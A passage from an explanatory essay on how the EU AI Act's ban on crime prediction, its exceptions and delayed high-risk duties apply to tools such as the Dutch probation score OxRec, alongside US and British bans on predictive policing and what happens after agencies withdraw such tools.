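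Drivers often did not learn the real reason for a stop until they asked questions or went to court. Laperruque calls this parallel construction, in which police conceal what prompted a stop by giving another justification. A driver who believes she was stopped for a broken light will not dispute the software's assessment of her road trip, and a judge who hears only about the light can't examine that assessment either. The press reports did not end this kind of policing, since the teams that choose drivers by their finances were revealed the following year.

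This programme would be easier to test than a bail tool, because officers usually know within the hour whether a stop turned up anything illegal. The Border Patrol could publish how many flagged drivers it had stopped and how many had done nothing wrong, without revealing which routes the software counts as suspicious.

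## What existing bans cover and what happens after a tool is withdrawn

The European Union has banned some crime prediction since February 2025, but the ban does not cover most risk scores used by courts and probation offices. Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, prohibits selling, introducing or using an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on that person's traits and characteristics. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

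### What Article 5(1)(d) forbids

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the article in the same month. They do not bind the courts, but regulators will probably follow them. Together with the Act's own definitions, they give the main terms these meanings:

| Term | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Software that infers from its input how to produce a prediction | Paper forms, and simple software that follows rules written entirely by people |
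| Natural person | Individuals, including anyone matched to a group profile | Companies and, in principle, places |
| Criminal offence | Crimes and reoffending, at any stage from prevention to life after prison | Administrative offences, such as petty traffic offences |
| Profiling, or traits and characteristics | Automated evaluation of personal data, or facts such as nationality, address, debts and type of car | Facts about a particular crime |
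| Solely | Predictions that rest on nothing else | Predictions in which other evidence plays a real part |

Whether the ban applies usually depends on the word "solely". The Commission requires any other element in the assessment to be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that agencies can't evade the ban by adding a token step. The Commission assumes that the ban covers a system that predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The ban probably also covers a police tool that rates a child as a likely offender because a sibling or friend has a high score.

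The Commission's examples of permitted tools are much closer to the ones American courts use. A judge deciding on pretrial detention may consult a tool trained on criminal histories, age groups, income and employment. A prison may use a profile to support a decision on early release. The article refers to a person's "involvement" in a criminal activity, which seems to mean a crime under investigation, but the Commission extends the exception to forecasts about people already convicted. A conviction is a verifiable fact, but it is only weak evidence that the person will commit another crime.

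Software that forecasts crime on a map falls outside the EU AI Act's ban, but if a neighbourhood's crime risk is then used in a resident's own score, the European Commission treats the system as one that assesses people. According to the law enforcement examples on the Commission's AI Act help pages, map-based forecasts that identify nobody are also outside the Act's "high-risk" class, where strict duties apply. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, is therefore too broad in concluding that a system that does not meet one of the ban's conditions will be high-risk.

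### Benefit fraud and the ban on social scoring

Article 5(1)(d) probably does not cover a benefits office that looks for irregular payments rather than crimes, even if its checks later turn up evidence for a prosecutor. The limits of the ban are not entirely clear. The European Commission describes crime prediction as forward-looking "in principle", but one of its examples of a forbidden tool searches tax returns already filed for signs of criminal offences, using facts such as double nationality and number of children.

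Such an office could still break the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). It applies if a score based on people's behaviour or characteristics leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. The Commission's examples include a fraud model for household allowances that uses a spouse's nationality, and one for student housing grants that uses family status and level of education. The second resembles the Dutch student grant profile, which used type of education. An office may use lawfully collected data that is relevant to the benefit.

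The two bans treat human involvement differently. A meaningful human assessment can make a tool lawful under the crime prediction ban, but a social scoring system can be illegal even when an official also assesses further facts, if the score plays "a sufficiently important role" in the decision. The provider and the agency also have to show the regulator that their scoring is justified. If legislators had written the crime prediction ban in the same way, adding an officer to the process would not have been enough to make a tool lawful.

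### OxRec's legal classification

In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch inspectors classed OxRec as high-risk under these rules, not prohibited. They wrote that at first sight it met the definition of a prohibited system, because it uses profiling to predict whether people will commit crimes. They applied the exception because the probation officer makes the final estimate of risk and does not base it solely on the profile. Bijlsma and colleagues agree that OxRec would be prohibited without human involvement.

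The same inspectors later questioned how much that involvement was worth. The software automatically copied the percentage and the category into the officer's report. Officers did not learn enough about the tool to know for whom it was less reliable. The inspectors thought, based on the training material and the order of the screens, that OxRec seemed to have a prescriptive role rather than a purely supportive one. They did not ask whether this weakened the case for the exception.

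OxRec would probably have passed that test, because the officer's interview and questionnaire come before the score and amount to much more than a signature. The VU study also found that the score strongly influenced the officer's overall judgement but did not decide it. An office that cut the interview to save time could move closer to what the ban forbids, even with the same software.

The European Commission arrives at the same class by different reasoning. In its example of a tool for probation officers, the verifiable fact is that the person has already been convicted. For a similar prison tool, it mentions a conviction or detention on suspicion of a crime, but doesn't mention an official. On this reasoning, the ban gives a convicted person little protection, however closely officers follow the score. But the officer's role would still matter for a suspect who is neither convicted nor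 detained, and Dutch officers also used OxRec on people awaiting trial.

A footnote in the Commission's guidelines cites OxRec and its published Dutch validation study to illustrate the opportunities that crime prediction offers the authorities. When the guidelines appeared, the Dutch probation service's software had been applying the wrong formulas for about seven years.

### When a formula counts as AI

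All of this assumes that OxRec is an AI system. The probation service said it was not, because it does not keep learning while officers use it. The inspectors answered that the Act does not require continued learning. An AI system has to infer how to turn inputs into outputs, and in their view OxRec does this, because its developers estimated its weights from the records of Swedish prisoners.

The inspectors concluded that Static-99R and the two other tools for sexual offences fall outside the AI Act, because people had devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing. Those tools also rest on statistical research, and the exemption for rules written by people seems meant for simple software, such as a program that lists every customer who bought a product last month. They warn that a wide reading of "infer" could turn the Act into a statistics act that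 applies in schools, banks and hospitals, while a narrow reading could exclude a formula that affects someone's liberty. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide how to interpret the word.

Until then, under the inspectors' reading, the ban would not apply to the sexual offence tools even if no officer reviewed the result, although Dutch officers agreed with those tools slightly more often than with OxRec. A developer who rounded OxRec's weights into a points sheet could argue that people had written the rules. Some tools also work on paper, and a paper form is not a machine-based system under any reading. These gaps support Amnesty International's decision to include rule-based systems in its proposed ban.

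### Duties that begin in 2027 or 2030

An agency may use a high-risk system if it meets conditions on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. Its overseers need the competence to understand its limits and the authority to stop it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement cannot take a tool out of the high-risk class. A tool that is permitted only because an officer makes the final judgement must therefore still meet the conditions.

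Those conditions do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on crime prediction and social scoring |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk tools in fields such as policing, justice and benefits |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for public authorities' tools that were already in use |

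The duties apply earlier to a tool already in use if its design changes significantly on or after 2 December 2027. This gives the probation service a reason to finish repairing OxRec before that date and then leave it unchanged until 2030. The inspectorate wants the service to retrain the tool periodically, which is better for accuracy, but a regulator might count a full retraining as a significant change.

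The amendments also weakened an existing duty. Agencies previously had to ensure that staff who used AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. This is a change for the worse, because the ban's main exception depends on officials making a meaningful assessment. A more helpful amendment allows agencies that use a high-risk tool, and not only the companies that supply it, to process data on matters such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to check whether the tool is biased.

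### City bans in the United States

American bans are mostly local. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The ban had little immediate effect because the police chief had already suspended the software in 2017. Burglaries had fallen by almost 20 percent in the city's first six months with the software, but a before-and-after comparison in one city does not show that the software caused the drop. Oakland followed with a ban in January 2021.

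New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020. Its police had worked with the data company Palantir from 2012 to 2018, and for years hardly anyone in the city knew. In 2022 the council let police use facial recognition to investigate violent crimes, under conditions. The *Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officers had nevertheless been receiving live facial recognition alerts from a private network of cameras. Facial recognition identifies people and does not predict what they will do, but the episode shows that a rule about what the city buys and operates is of limited use if officers can get the results from someone else.

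Los Angeles ended two predictive policing programmes without a ban. In 2019 it dropped LASER, which listed people police considered likely to commit violence, after reviewers found that officers had labelled people inconsistently. In 2020 it dropped PredPol, citing budget constraints. The company that made PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and in 2023 SoundThinking, which already sold software for directing patrols, hired its engineers and acquired its patents. A city that had banned PredPol by name would have needed a new ban to cover the same technology under a different name or owner.

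### Proposals in Britain

Britain has no such ban. In May 2025 the Open Rights Group warned that the government was using sensitive data on hundreds of thousands of people to try to predict who was most likely to kill. The government described the project as research. That year the Green MP Siân Berry proposed amending the Crime and Policing Bill to ban predictive policing, but the House of Commons passed the bill without her amendment.

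In 2024 Tim Clement-Jones introduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords that would have set conditions on automated decision systems instead of banning them. Public authorities would have had to assess a system's effects before using it. The government did not support the bill. The local bans that campaigners want would be harder to pass in Britain than in California, because British councils do not run the police.

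### What officials used next

A ban removes a score, but officials still have to decide whom to release, investigate or supervise. These are some of the replacements:

| Place | What ended | What officials used next | What researchers or officials measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz | Crime forecasts for places | Other ways of planning patrols | No known study of crime, stops or disparities |
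| Amsterdam | The Smart Check pilot | Caseworkers' own screening, as before | The bias of model and staff, but apparently not what followed |
| Dutch probation | OxRec, during the pause | A questionnaire and a colleague's check | No published result so far |
| Dutch student grants | A risk profile | Random selection | How often each method found wrongful claims |
| Sweden | A model for checking parents' benefit claims | No clear public account | No known comparison |

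Amsterdam is unusual because it had already measured the bias of the caseworkers it went back to relying on.

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used its model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. The agency later stopped using the model, but without figures on whom it has investigated since, outsiders can't tell whether those groups are better off.

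The European Commission notes that Poland gave up a tool that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each offered different kinds of help, after it was deemed unconstitutional. Job centre staff could change the result but had done so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. After the tool was withdrawn, staff had to make a judgement they had almost always left to it. A study of how jobseekers fared afterwards could have helped show whether staff could still make that judgement well, but there seems to be none.

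### The retreat from scores before trial

In the United States, support for pretrial risk scores weakened in 2020. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted them, withdrew its support that February because of their effect on racial inequality. In November, about 56 percent of California voters rejected a law that would have replaced money bail with risk scores. Some opponents objected to the algorithms, while bail companies wanted to keep their business. California kept money bail, and its counties could still use scores as advice.

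New York went further with fixed rules. Since January 2020 its courts have had to release without bail most people charged with misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. Researchers at John Jay College compared defendants in New York City who were released under the law with similar earlier defendants for whom judges had set bail. Within two years police had rearrested 44 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second. However, rearrests rose under the new rule among people with a substantial recent criminal history. The study is good evidence that a court can release many people without predicting anything about them. But it compared the rule with bail set by judges, not with a risk score, so it does not show what a court loses by giving up a score.

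### How to measure a withdrawal

Trials that introduced a tool at random give a better idea of what withdrawal might do, because half the cases had no score. In Dane County, judges got about the same results with or without the printout, so a similar county could probably drop the tool without much harm. In Colorado, children whose cases had no score went to hospital with injuries more often. Banning that tool might therefore lead to more injuries among children, although the trial's main result was only narrowly statistically significant. Neither trial studied officials who had relied on a tool for years and may have lost some of the skill they would need without it.

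The pause in the Netherlands could fill part of this gap. At the usual rate, officers write almost 22,000 advisory reports in six months. Researchers could compare reports written with and without OxRec to see how often officers choose low, medium or high risk, how long each report takes, and whether defendants from poorer neighbourhoods get different ratings. It would take another two years to see who reoffended. The service also changed its working method during the pause, so bringing the repaired tool back in randomly chosen offices first would allow a fairer comparison.

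Agencies mention extra workload more than any other effect of withdrawing a tool, but they document it least. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the probation service had warned that stopping OxRec would have very adverse effects on its operations, but the inspectors did not investigate those effects. The tool has only 13 questions, and officers complete the full questionnaire anyway, so the time saved may come mainly from having to think and explain less, as some officers said. If so, part of the extra work during the pause is the human assessment that was needed for the tool's use to be lawful.

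### Enforcing a ban

A ban is easier to state than a list of conditions, and under a ban an agency can't negotiate over error rates. But an inspector enforcing the European ban has to find out whether an official's assessment was meaningful, and a signature and two paragraphs of reasons don't show this. The Court of Justice gave some guidance in a 2022 case on screening air passengers for links to serious crime, when it required staff to review each match themselves using objective criteria. This requirement makes a review easier to check, though officials can learn to write down the expected criteria after accepting the tool's score.

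Regulators could get better evidence by making officials record their own estimate before they see the score. Suppose an officer's first estimates match a tool's category in 60 percent of cases and the final ones match in 98 percent. The officer has switched to the tool's category in nearly every disagreement, and an inspector could fairly conclude that the human assessment adds little. OxRec's software showed the score first, so its records don't allow this comparison.

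Legislators could also write a ban that does not depend on what officials think. They could forbid probation services from putting scores in reports to courts, or police from keeping scored lists of people. An inspector could check compliance by looking at the reports and the software. Such a ban would be stricter and would forbid some scores that might have improved decisions, but an agency could not avoid it by adding a reviewer.

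About a year after the European guidelines appeared, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no regulator had announced any enforcement action over the Act's forbidden practices. This may mean that agencies are obeying the bans, that nobody is checking for violations, or that the exceptions cover nearly everything agencies want to do. The Act also lets each member state decide to what extent it can fine its own public authorities.

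### Enforcing conditions

Conditional permission demands more of inspectors than a ban does, because they have to test accuracy, software, data and staff behaviour. The European Union cited delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons for its 2026 amendments. In the Netherlands, the data protection authority was still only the proposed supervisor for high-risk uses when Bijlsma and colleagues published their article in July. They warn that the many regulators across 27 countries may interpret the same terms differently.

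The Dutch inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms took from January to October 2025 and examined four tools in detail. At that pace, one team would need almost 21 years to examine 100 tools. Later investigations should be quicker, and much of the work needs no statistics. For example, the probation service had never carried out the privacy assessment that European law requires for tools that profile people. It had assessed its advisory process as a whole, but any inspector who read that assessment could have seen that it did not mention algorithms.

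Even so, the inspection got the service to correct OxRec's formulas and then pause the tool, which Article 5(1)(d) had left in use. The inspectors read the code and applied existing rules on privacy and discrimination, years before the high-risk duties take effect. This is the best evidence that conditions can work, but the correction came after seven years of wrong scores, and only because the inspectorate had decided to inspect the tool.

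A flat ban would have spared the inspectors most of that work, because they would only have had to establish that the probation service was using a forbidden tool. They would still have had to know about the tool, which would have been easy because every advisory report named OxRec. The partnership between the New Orleans police and Palantir went almost unnoticed for years, and during that time nobody could have enforced a ban or a set of conditions against it.
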